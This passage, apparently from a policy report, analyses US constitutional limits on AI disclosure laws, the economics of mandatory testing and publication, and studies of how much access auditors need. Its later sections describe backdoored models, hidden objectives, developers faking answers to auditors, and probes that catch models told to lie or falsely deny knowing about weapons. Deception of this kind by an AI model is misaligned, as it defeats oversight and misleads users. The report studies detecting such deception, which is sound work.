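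The court allowed the state to enforce the first two reporting duties, which cover emissions from a company's own operations and from the energy it buys. It treated these figures as commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted that investors needed accurate data. It applied strict scrutiny to the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions, which concern other people's conduct, and found that duty likely unconstitutional.

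The court also ruled against the risk reports, which would have required companies to predict legislation, litigation and damage to their reputations, and to judge how climate change should affect their strategy. It considered these to be subjective judgements on a politically contested subject, and thought California could have encouraged voluntary disclosure instead. The ruling is preliminary, and National Law Review's *Split Decision* (2026) notes that the panel was divided.

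By this reasoning, a duty to publish evaluation scores or incident counts looks fairly safe from constitutional challenge, because these are facts about the developer's own product. A duty to publish a summary of a catastrophic risk assessment is more open to challenge, because the summary predicts what a model might help other people do. This is a difficulty for SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, which require the summaries but do not expressly require the scores. A state could answer that the developer has already made these assessments under its own framework, and that there is little controversy over whether biological attacks are wrong.

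In June 2026, Sokhansanj and Arnold still discussed a legal challenge to laws like SB 53 as a future possibility, and no developer appears to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act since. Most large developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so they may have little to gain from a lawsuit.

Opponents can also argue that federal law pre-empts, or overrides, the state acts. President Trump's order against state AI laws relies partly on this argument, but an executive order alone cannot override a state statute.

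### The objection from a16z

Writing for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, Perault argues more broadly that many proposed disclosure mandates are unconstitutional for the reasons the Ninth Circuit gave in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice*. A company that has to speculate about future safety risks or bias must express an opinion, often on a politically charged subject.

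Perault also argues that penalising errors is costly, because a company has to pay people to check every statement. A large platform may have thousands of lawyers, while a start-up may not have a general counsel, and each state with its own rules adds to the work. He fears that such laws will strengthen the largest companies. He would require only a short fact sheet giving a model's release date, training data cutoff and languages, the company's headquarters location, and a link to the terms of service. He might add scores on well-established benchmarks.

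The argument about cost is weak against the state frontier laws, because they require frameworks and risk summaries only from large developers. Their requirements for smaller developers are close to Perault's own fact sheet.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* takes the opposing view on the constitutional question. The institute, which defends free speech, filed a brief supporting California against xAI on the First Amendment claim. It argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. On that view, requiring a very large company to state how its model performed in a safety test is ordinary regulation, much like requiring a carmaker to state fuel consumption. Perault would accept requiring some benchmark scores, so the disagreement is mainly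 about forecasts and opinions.

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts and to tie them to the product. But the facts that are easiest to defend in court may be hard to check. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it, so outsiders can seldom verify a summary of its training data from the finished model alone and would need access to the data.

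### Inspection as a search

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects a business's records as well as a home. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a guest register and show it to any police officer who asked, and an owner who refused could be arrested on the spot. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty.

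The Court required only a small change. Hotels still had to keep the register, and police could demand it with an administrative subpoena, a written order that an official can issue without suspecting a crime. A hotel that objected could ask for a review before complying, and officers who feared tampering could guard the register in the meantime.

A state could therefore give its AI regulator a standing power to demand test records, provided a developer could contest a demand before paying a fine for refusing it. The regulator would usually win, because courts since *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) have generally enforced such demands if they are within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. The main drawback is delay, which matters when a company plans to release a model within a week.

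This is a much milder limit than the First Amendment's, which can stop a state from requiring a given statement at all. A demand for existing test logs also looks less like compelled speech than a duty to write a new assessment, since handing over logs does not require the developer to express anything.

Officials can sometimes inspect without prior review in "closely regulated" industries. The *Patel* majority counted only four that the Court had recognised (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and running a car junkyard) and refused to add hotels. Frontier AI has had its own state laws only since 2026, so a legislature would take a risk by relying on this exception.

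A law that places outside evaluators inside a company could also raise a property claim. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken growers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter their farms. The Court added that health and safety inspections would generally not be takings when the government requires them as a condition of a permit. None of the state frontier laws requires developers to get a permit before releasing a model.

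### Trade secrets handed to a regulator

A trade secret is information that a company keeps confidential and that is valuable because rivals do not have it. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) shows that this definition can cover training data, testing procedures, knowledge of what does not work, and even the fact that a company has achieved a particular capability.

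*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) is the leading case on secrets a company gave to a regulator. Monsanto had submitted data about its pesticides to the Environmental Protection Agency, some of it under an assurance of confidentiality, and Congress then changed the law to allow publication. The Supreme Court held that publishing the data covered by the assurance would take Monsanto's property, because Monsanto had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" of secrecy. The company had no such expectation for data it submitted after the change. The government may take property if it pays, but having to pay for a valuable secret could deter a state from publishing it.

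The public-records exemption for incident reports and internal-use summaries looks much like the assurance Monsanto received. A legislature could probably end the exemption later for new documents, but it might have to compensate developers if publication revealed trade secrets in documents already submitted.

Courts disagree about whether companies can expect secrecy when they received no assurance of it. In 2002 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in New England, struck down a law that would have let a state publish the ingredients of tobacco products. The court reasoned that the industry could expect secrecy because it had long kept the ingredients private. According to the drug industry, the Ninth Circuit held in a case about an Oregon drug-price law that manufacturers in a highly regulated industry cannot expect their secrets to remain confidential (Bloomberg Law, *Pharma Group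 Tells Justices Oregon Law Threatens Trade Secrets*, 2026).

### Redaction and official secrecy

Hattingh argues that a broad right to redact can leave a published framework with little useful content, even if the developer acts honestly. Suppose a company invents an efficient new safety test that any rival could copy after learning its basic idea. The company could lawfully redact the whole procedure, leaving readers unable to judge whether the test was any good. Companies also have an incentive to redact material that is only arguably secret, because courts rarely examine such claims. Hattingh was writing about draft bills, but the enacted laws have the same weakness.

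He proposes barring developers from claiming trade secrecy over information the public needs to understand a catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. Developers would submit their redactions, with reasons, to the attorney general, who could challenge them after hearing the company's side. Federal rules on hazardous chemicals already require companies to justify claims of secrecy and let members of the public petition for a challenge.

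Hattingh also thinks legislatures should act early, because an unlimited right to redact may create the expectation of secrecy that makes later disclosure a taking. The First Circuit's decision supports that concern, though the Ninth Circuit's decision would make it less serious in California.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires officials and the experts who help them to protect trade secrets and source code, request only strictly necessary data, and delete the data when they are no longer needed. The Act gives developers no general right to redact trade secrets from what they send to the AI Office, so this protection depends on officials keeping their files secure. An office that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target for spies.

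A similar US law, the Trade Secrets Act, generally forbids federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless another law authorises it. National Law Review's *DOJ Signals Broader FDA Disclosure Authority* (2026) describes a Justice Department opinion that the Food and Drug Administration could write rules allowing wider disclosure when there is imminent danger to health. Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power to warn the public in an emergency.

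### Questions no court has settled

The Supreme Court may soon reconsider the Ninth Circuit's approach. In June 2026 it asked the federal government whether to hear *PhRMA v. O'Day*, the drug industry's appeal against the Oregon law. The Court makes such a request in only about a dozen cases a term, according to Morgan's *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge* (2026). The questions listed on SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O’Day* cover the test for reporting duties and whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever expect their trade secrets to stay secret.

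xAI (2026) argued in a brief in the case that compelled speech typically triggers strict scrutiny. If the justices adopted that view, even a duty to publish test scores would be hard to defend, and states would have more reason to rely on access to existing records.

No court has decided whether a developer's assessment of catastrophic risk is commercial speech, or whether frontier AI is a closely regulated industry. It is also unclear whether an Illinois auditor would be conducting a search on the state's behalf. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. The amendment might not apply to an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

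## What economic theory predicts about forced publication and inspection

If the courts uphold a disclosure duty, its effect will depend on how developers respond. Economists have modelled such responses since the early 1980s, mostly for ordinary consumer products. They disagree about whether governments need to force publication, and some models imply that forcing it can leave the public knowing less.

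### Why a good firm might publish unasked

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If a label says "at least six", a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. A blank label suggests an empty box. The seller therefore does best to state the true number, even as a monopolist.

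Economists use the term unravelling for the process that leads sellers to disclose their quality voluntarily. The best seller discloses so that buyers won't mistake its product for an average one. That lowers the average quality of the silent sellers, so the next best discloses too, and so on down to the worst. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar conclusion about salesmen when customers assume that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. If AI worked this way, the developer with the safest model would publish its test results, its rivals would follow, and customers would treat any silent developer's model as dangerous. The law would only need to forbid lying, which the state frontier acts already do for statements about catastrophic risk.

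Unravelling happens only if publishing costs almost nothing, buyers can check what they read, they know that the seller has the information, and they are suspicious enough to treat silence as bad news. None of these conditions holds for frontier AI.

Grossman's examples show why checking matters. A doctor can usefully say which medical school he attended, but not that he is "the best ulcer doctor in the world", because nobody can verify that. A developer's statement that its model adds little to the risk of a biological attack is closer to the second claim. Even several years without an attack would not prove it, since the developer may have been lucky.

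Publishing also carries risks for developers. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) explains that AI companies may withhold test results even from the government because they worry about leaks, trade secrets, their reputations and sometimes prosecution. For example, if a model could work out classified nuclear information, the people who prompted it to do so might have broken the Atomic Energy Act. A developer with good results could therefore have legitimate reasons not to disclose them, which makes silence harder to interpret.

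Many customers are not suspicious either. A small business owner who uses a chatbot to write invoices has probably never wondered whether the model could help someone make a weapon. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) studies a monopolist whose product might harm its customers, some of whom don't know about the risk. The more such customers there are, the less likely the firm is to disclose the harm.

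Customers may also care little about a model's catastrophic risks, since those who expect no harm to themselves have little reason to demand a lower price. A buyer of apples pays less for a half-empty box because he wants to eat the apples, but most victims of a catastrophe caused by AI would never have bought the model.

*When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that unravelling is often incomplete in practice, and that AI companies can choose which benchmark results to include in a voluntary model card. The market alone probably won't make developers reveal their worst results, which is a good argument for a legal duty.

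### How a duty to publish can discourage testing

The apple seller already knows what is in the box, but a developer may have to pay for a test to find out how dangerous its model is. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse how disclosure rules affect the decision whether to test.

Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. Releasing it is worth 100 to the developer if outsiders think it is safe and 40 if they think it is dangerous. If nobody has tested it, releasing it is worth the weighted average, 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. A test costs 5 and shows for certain whether the model is dangerous, but outsiders cannot see whether the developer ran it.

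If a developer must publish every result, it can expect 83 on average from testing, which is 88 minus the 5 it paid for the test. If it doesn't test, it has nothing to publish and keeps the full 88, so it chooses not to test and the public learns nothing.

Now suppose that publication is voluntary and that outsiders still value a silent developer's model at 88. The developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one, so testing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 88 − 5 = 92.6, more than the 88 it gets without testing. But outsiders can do the same calculation. Once they expect the developer to test, they take silence as a sign of danger and value a silent developer's model at only 40. The developer still tests, because testing is then worth 83 and not testing is worth 40.

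In this example, outsiders learn which models are dangerous if publication is voluntary, but learn nothing if it is compulsory. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) describes the same paradox, in which a seller will test and disclose unless disclosure is mandatory. The developer in the example is better off under the duty, with 88 instead of 83. A company's support for a publication law is therefore weak evidence that the law will make it reveal more.

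Voluntary publication works this well only because every developer in the example can test cheaply. If half of them had to pay 30 for a test, they would not run it. The models without published results would then include untested ones as well as ones that had failed. One in three of these models would be dangerous, so outsiders would value each at 80. A developer with a bad result could then get 80 by saying nothing, twice what it would get by publishing.

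Polinsky and Shavell say that firms that hide bad results "ride on the coattails" of firms that never tested. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* cites a series of models, going back to Dye (1985), in which sellers hide bad news this way. A voluntary disclosure rule encourages testing but lets firms hide some bad results. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either a voluntary or a mandatory rule can be better for society, and they could not find a simple condition that determines which.

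In the full model, a duty to publish reduces testing but does not eliminate it, because a firm that knows its product's risk can set a better price. If *h* is the expected harm, π(*h*) is the firm's profit when everyone knows *h*, and E is an average over the possible levels of harm, the information is worth E[π(*h*)] − π(E[*h*]) to the firm. This value is always positive. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, it is exactly half of what the information is worth to society, so firms test too little. In the example above, the duty stops testing altogether because the example leaves out pricing.

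Other work gives more support to mandatory disclosure. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, recount a result from Shavell (1994) that a mandatory rule gives the best possible outcome if buyer and seller start with the same information. A voluntary rule can encourage sellers to run wasteful tests, which help them get a better price without helping anyone make a better decision. But Bar-Gill and Porat show that the mandatory rule loses this advantage when the seller knows more from the start, as a frontier developer almost certainly does.

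### Requiring the test, or repairing the model

A legislature can require developers to run the test as well as publish its result. If a developer is certain to pay a fine of 10 for not testing, an untested release is worth 78 to it and a tested one 83, so it tests. In this example, any certain penalty above 5 is enough.

The EU's AI Act imposes a duty of this kind on developers of models with systemic risk. The American state laws require large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a developer could promise fewer tests in order to have fewer bad results to report.

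Officials may struggle to specify the right tests. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is poisonous. If regulators leave such gaps for bicycles and mattresses, they will probably leave larger ones for AI models, whose capabilities change every few months.

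Leaving the choice to developers also has a drawback. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) predicts that sellers who choose their own tests will mostly use simple pass/fail ones, and that a planner could do better by raising the standard for a pass. A developer that reports only that its model stayed below the developer's own danger threshold has published something close to a pass/fail result.

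An inspector who can see which tests a developer ran makes a duty to test enforceable. The inspector can also tell a developer that hid a test result from one that never ran the test. Polinsky and Shavell's mandatory disclosure rule assumes that the state can at least sometimes find out whether a firm has information. They note that the state, unlike a private auditor, can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. Their rule therefore depends on a kind of access right, which SB 53 does not provide.

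Besides seeing the records, the inspector needs to be able to seek a fine, delay the release or run the test itself. Otherwise, even if everyone knew that a developer had not tested its model, the release would still be worth 88 and the developer would still save the cost of the test.

Another option is to require developers to prove that their models are safe before release. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) argues that when the regulator must prove a breach, developers have considerable room to evade the rules because they know much more about their models than the regulator does. If developers had to prove safety instead, an untested model would be worth nothing to them.

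The problem also shrinks if developers can fix what they find. If a repair costs 10 and makes a dangerous model safe, testing is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 90 − 5 = 93 even when the developer must publish everything. Testing is worthwhile whenever the repair costs less than 35. If the repair is free but only partly works, testing is worthwhile as long as the repaired model is worth more than 65.

The developer's expected value under each rule is as follows:

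| Rule | If it tests | If it does not test | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must publish every result | 83 | 88 | No test |
| Publication is voluntary and outsiders distrust silence | 83 | 40 | Test |
| Must publish, with a certain fine of 10 for not testing | 83 | 78 | Test |
| Must publish, and a repair costs 10 | 93 | 88 | Test |

A publication duty would probably do little to discourage developers from looking for weaknesses that they can block with a new filter. It is more likely to discourage research into whether a model deceives its users, if the developer doubts that it could train the model to stop. It would probably not stop the many tests that developers run to improve their products.

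Reporting test results confidentially to an authority should discourage testing less than publishing them does, provided the authority keeps bad results private. But if the authority can hold back a release because of bad results, the developer again has a reason not to test.

The effect of publication rules also depends on liability. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell find that customers who expect full compensation ignore the risk, so the two publication rules have the same effect. The firm still wants to know the risk because it must pay for the harm. But a developer cannot pay in full for a catastrophe that costs more than its assets, so strict liability would be weakest against the risks that the frontier acts address.

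### Effort moves to what others can measure

Publication can also change what a developer works on. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) sets out the standard model of this problem. A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. If more effort on one task makes effort on another harder, a larger reward for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on creative thinking. If the neglected task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a fixed wage.

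Suppose a developer has 40 safety staff and must publish how often its model refuses dangerous chemistry questions, but no agreed score exists for how likely the model is to escape human control. If customers compare the published refusal rates, a manager could move ten people from work on control to work on chemistry, which could improve the refusal rate while making the model more dangerous overall.

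*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses a related worry, "safetywashing", in which companies appear safer by meeting formal metrics that do little for actual safety. Some hospitals and schools have similarly improved their published scores without improving their work. The paper recommends aiming disclosure duties at substantive safety outcomes, which is sensible, but nobody yet knows how to measure the outcome for loss of control.

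An inspector can reduce the distortion by choosing what to examine after the developer has finished its work, because the developer then has to prepare for many possible questions instead of one known score. This works only if the inspector has a reason to search thoroughly. *Both eyes open* (2023) models private regulators who check AI companies for the government. The government could pay them a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, but this income would disappear as companies became safer. Or it could pay every regulator in advance and take the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. Illinois uses neither method for its auditors, who are paid by the developers.

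Competitors have a strong motive to look for each other's violations. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, show that when a regulator tests products, competitors test them less, and firms may then put less effort into complying. They favour leaving the testing to competitors in industries with a moderate number of firms that have strong brands and high-quality products, a description that fits frontier AI fairly well. In their model, though, a competitor that finds a violation can get the product blocked from sale, and the state frontier laws don't offer that reward. Competitors also can't test a model that its developer uses only internally.

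### When a fine deters a false statement

A developer could also lie about its results. In the usual economic model, a company that cares only about money lies if the gain from lying is larger than the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine.

California caps the fine for one violation at $1 million. If a false statement is worth $5 million to a developer, that fine alone cannot deter it, because the company would keep $4 million even if the state always caught the lie. The European maximum is 3 per cent of turnover, which is $1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of $40 billion. That fine deters the same lie once the probability of detection exceeds 5 ÷ 1,200, or about 0.42 per cent.

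Better access for inspectors is therefore worth much more where fines are large. If access raised the chance of detection from 1 to 50 per cent, the expected fine under the $1 million cap would rise from $10,000 to $500,000, still far below the gain. Under the European maximum it would rise from $12 million to $600 million.

Deterrence is probably harder than the 0.42 per cent figure suggests. If regulators imposed a tenth of the maximum fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 4.2 per cent. If the lie let the company release a model early and earn an extra $500 million, the chance would have to exceed 42 per cent even with the maximum fine. Outsiders are unlikely to catch nearly half of all such lies from published documents alone, so a regulator would need to see the records. But the calculation leaves out lawsuits and lost customers, which could cost a company far more than a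 Californian fine.

### Models of competition between AI developers

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models two AI developers that repeatedly choose whether to take safety precautions and share the market according to their speed. A developer that skips the precautions moves faster but earns nothing in any round in which it is found out. If skipping them doubles its speed, its market share against a careful rival rises from half to two-thirds. Leaving aside the cost of the precautions and any prize for finishing first, the chance of exposure must exceed 25 per cent to remove the advantage.

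*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies what happens when rivals cannot see each other's latest work. Two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed, slower pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each might agree to go no faster than safety research if it trusted the other to do the same.

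Secrecy makes this restraint harder to maintain. If safety research advances at 60 per cent of the maximum speed of AI development, and internal models stay hidden for six months, a firm can secretly develop at full speed and build a lead worth 2.4 months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the risk of disaster is low, the firms never hold back together. When it is high enough, they can do so however long it takes to discover a rival's progress. At intermediate levels of risk, joint restraint lasts only if that delay is below a certain threshold.

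Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay. For that to work, rivals would have to learn what the evaluators saw, so a confidential report to a regulator would not help. A duty to publish the capabilities of internal models could help, but none of the state laws contains one. Transparency would not guarantee restraint, because in this model two firms will both race if each expects the other to, however short the delay.

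No model yet compares publication duties with access rights for frontier developers in any detail. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a simulation that researchers could use to study transparency mandates and audits, but leaves that work to others.

### Whether anyone acts on the information

In most of these models, outsiders read what a firm publishes and respond sensibly. Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil used eighteen case studies to examine when this happens in practice in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They argue that disclosure works only when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when firms notice the resulting change in behaviour and respond by reducing the risk.

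A bank that reads that one of two AI models is harder to hijack with a malicious email might buy that model, which gives the other developer a reason to fix the weakness. The bank has much less reason to compare the models' results on a biological-weapons test, so pressure on the developer would have to come from someone else, such as a regulator or a journalist.

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider doubt that disclosure works even for ordinary purchases. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), they argue that people seldom read disclosures, often cannot understand them and receive far too many to deal with. They say legislators keep adding more because disclosure looks cheap and offends few people. *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, a reply to them, argues that the evidence is more mixed. It cites eighteen case studies, in which some disclosure rules worked well and others did not,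 and similar findings from marketing research.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's criticism is strongest for documents such as loan agreements and medical consent forms, which ordinary people sign in a hurry. It probably applies less to frontier safety reports, because many of their likely readers, such as officials, reporters and rival developers, read long documents for a living. Publication may work with only a few expert readers if they have some power over the developer or can reach people who do.

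An outside assessor also depends on others to act on its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that if assessors publish nothing about their work, the public cannot judge how good the review was, and developers face no public pressure to deal with serious concerns. An assessor who finds a hidden test result but is allowed to tell only the developer must rely on the developer to act on it.

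## Experiments on how much access an auditor of AI models needs

An auditor deters a developer from hiding something only if the auditor has a fair chance of finding it, which depends partly on what the auditor can see. To measure how much each kind of access helps, researchers test auditing methods on models with known faults, which the researchers have often planted themselves.

### What access can include

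*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, information about it, and the time an auditor has to work with both. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adds technical help from the developer's staff.

A language model processes a question through a series of layers. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way, and its hidden layers are those between the input and the output. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on new examples.

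| Access | What the auditor gets | What it helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to the auditor's own questions, sometimes with the model's written reasoning, or from a version without safety training | Finding dangerous abilities before release |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability the model gave each word | Reaching firmer estimates from fewer questions |
| White-box | All activations, and freedom to retrain the model | Searching for faults that ordinary questions miss |
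| Information | Details of training data, settings, safeguards and the developer's own tests | Choosing better tests and checking the developer's claims |
| Staff | Help from the engineers who built the model | Setting up difficult tests quickly |
| Time | Days or weeks with the model | Designing new tests and repeating failed ones |

Researchers define grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, while Casper and colleagues count that as white-box access. A law that granted "grey-box access" without defining it would invite disputes over whether auditors may fine-tune the model.

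The EU's code of practice has a similar gap, since it calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. The lowest combines black-box access with basic information, and might suit a minor update. The middle level, which they think developers could offer now, adds fine-tuning, word probabilities and a detailed account of the developer's test methods. The highest gives white-box access and full internal reports, and might suit a model whose release depends on the result. Auditors would have at least 20 business days at every level, the period the code gives as appropriate for most evaluations.

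### The case against testing outputs alone

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor who can only ask questions has to guess which of a practically unlimited number to ask. Suppose a model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase triggers. The model could answer thousands of test questions normally, and the auditor would have no reason to try the phrase. With white-box access, the auditor can calculate how small changes to a question would affect the answer and use this to search systematically for failures.

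Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. Black-box tests can show only that it didn't do so in the conversations the auditor tried. If the auditor couldn't tell from the model's activations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence that the model could not tailor its answers to the user's politics.

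Fine-tuning gives auditors another way to look for dangerous capabilities. Safety training can stop a model from using harmful knowledge without removing it, and a little further training sometimes makes that knowledge usable again. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can check for this before someone else does.

Casper and colleagues base this argument on a survey of earlier research, much of it on image recognition, where white-box methods have a clearer advantage than with text. They concede that some black-box attacks on language models, including prompts written by people, are competitive with white-box attacks. Three of the researchers worked at Apollo Research, which evaluates models and would benefit from deeper access.

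Google took the opposite position when it lobbied the EU over the AI Act in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to check a system than reading its source code, such as testing its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a more moderate view, treating black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit because the method works on any model, exposes fewer secrets and shows how the system behaves. It leaves open when an auditor needs more access.

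In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) had teams compete to discover a hidden objective in a language model. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to an API (a connection for sending questions and receiving answers) did not. This result supports Casper and colleagues, but a contest between teams cannot separate the effect of access from the effect of skill. The successful team also had both the weights and the data, so the comparison doesn't show which of them mattered.

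### Varying access, data and compute together

In their November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues replaced human teams with a probe, a small neural network trained on examples with known answers to give a verdict. They varied how much of the model's internals the probe could access, how many queries or sample replies it had, and its size. They used the probe's size to measure computing power, so the study gives little evidence of how much computing power tests on a large model would need. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices.

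One set of probes tested 1,650 small classifiers, programs that answer yes or no, for fairness by estimating the gap between two groups' rates of "yes" answers. For example, if a lender's model approved 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women, the gap would be 15 percentage points. With reasonably large probes, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 4 to 10 points. Using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and seeing inside the model cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

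This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. If the true approval rate is 50 per cent in both groups and an auditor samples 50 people from each, the difference between the two sample rates will typically be wrong by about 8 percentage points by chance. With 5,000 people per group, the typical error falls to 0.8 points. An auditor of this kind mainly needs permission to send many queries.

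A dishonest developer might run an auditor's query through the model but report the answer to a different query. Another set of probes was tested on detecting such swaps in the answers of about 1,500 small classifiers.

Goyal and colleagues scored the results by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe rates a randomly chosen substituted answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means that the probe always ranks the pair correctly. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on where the auditor draws the line between suspicious and acceptable.

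Probes given only yes or no answers scored 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Access to the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06 and the one nearest the input 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. These gains bring the average to about 0.69, so even with full access a probe would rank roughly three pairs in ten wrongly. That average includes audits with only one query per model, and results improved with more queries, up to about 100.

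The researchers deliberately chose substitutes that were hard to spot. When they used a cruder method, the raw score alone gave nearly perfect detection. The value of deeper access depends on how carefully the developer cheats. Goyal and colleagues suggest that several layers of activations are harder to fake than a single answer, but they did not simulate a developer trying to fake them. An auditor who could run the queries without the developer's involvement would be harder to cheat in this way.

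### Detecting lies in language models

The study's most relevant results for frontier AI come from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download. A user asked each model whether a simple statement, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", was true. A separate instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive the user, and the probe had to identify the lies without access to that instruction.

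The table shows average AUROC scores for the largest probes. The "no hidden layers" column includes word probabilities as well as the text of the replies. With the text alone, 3,000 replies gave an average of 0.86.

| Model | 3,000 replies, no hidden layers | 100 replies, one hidden layer | 3,000 replies, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
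| Llama | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

On average, 100 replies with one hidden layer were slightly more useful than 3,000 replies alone, and 3,000 replies with one layer were the most useful. But the layer's advantage over the extra replies depends on Qwen. Without that model, 3,000 replies alone would average 0.910 and 100 replies with one layer would average 0.905.

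The useful layer was the one closest to the output, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less on average. The probe received only an average of that layer's numbers over the reply, compressed to 256 values. A developer could probably supply these values through an API without handing over the model. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

Goyal and colleagues call the trade-off between access, data and compute an exchange rate. They draw lines through all the combinations that give the same result. For Mistral, 180 replies with access to one hidden layer scored 0.884, almost the same as 3,000 replies without it, so access to that layer took the place of about 2,800 replies. A developer that didn't want to reveal any activations could have offered the auditor more data instead.

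The same offer would have been poor for Qwen, where 3,000 replies without the layer scored far below 100 replies with it. For substituted answers, no amount of data made up for seeing only the outputs. Charnock and colleagues had argued ten months earlier that different kinds of access do not appear to be substitutes, because some backdoors are very hard to find from outside even with the full training data. The two positions are partly compatible, because more data can replace access only when the outputs contain some trace of the fault.

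An auditor could not easily use an exchange rate in a negotiation, because calculating one requires full access to a model and a set of known answers. Regulators could estimate rates on open models, but the results for Mistral and Qwen show that a rate from one model might fit another badly.

### Lies the probe had not seen

All the scores in the table are for the type of lie the probes were trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tried the probes on unfamiliar lies. In one test, a user stated a harmful purpose and the model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question about weapons or hacking. In another, the model gave the wrong letter in answer to multiple-choice questions on the same subjects. The last test used false descriptions of the model's own character.

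With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. On the multiple-choice lies, the scores for Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than chance. Both scores were higher, at 0.57 and 0.56, when the probes had access to word probabilities but no hidden layers. More training data also lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies when the probes had access to hidden layers.

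The probes may have learned to recognise the effects of an instruction to lie, and the multiple-choice test contained no such instruction. If so, more access and data would have made them better at recognising the wrong thing. This is a serious problem for audits of frontier models. Auditors can easily collect examples of a model lying about cities on request, but they may have few examples of the lies they most need to catch, such as a model falsely denying that it knows how to make a weapon.

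### Auditors who choose their own questions

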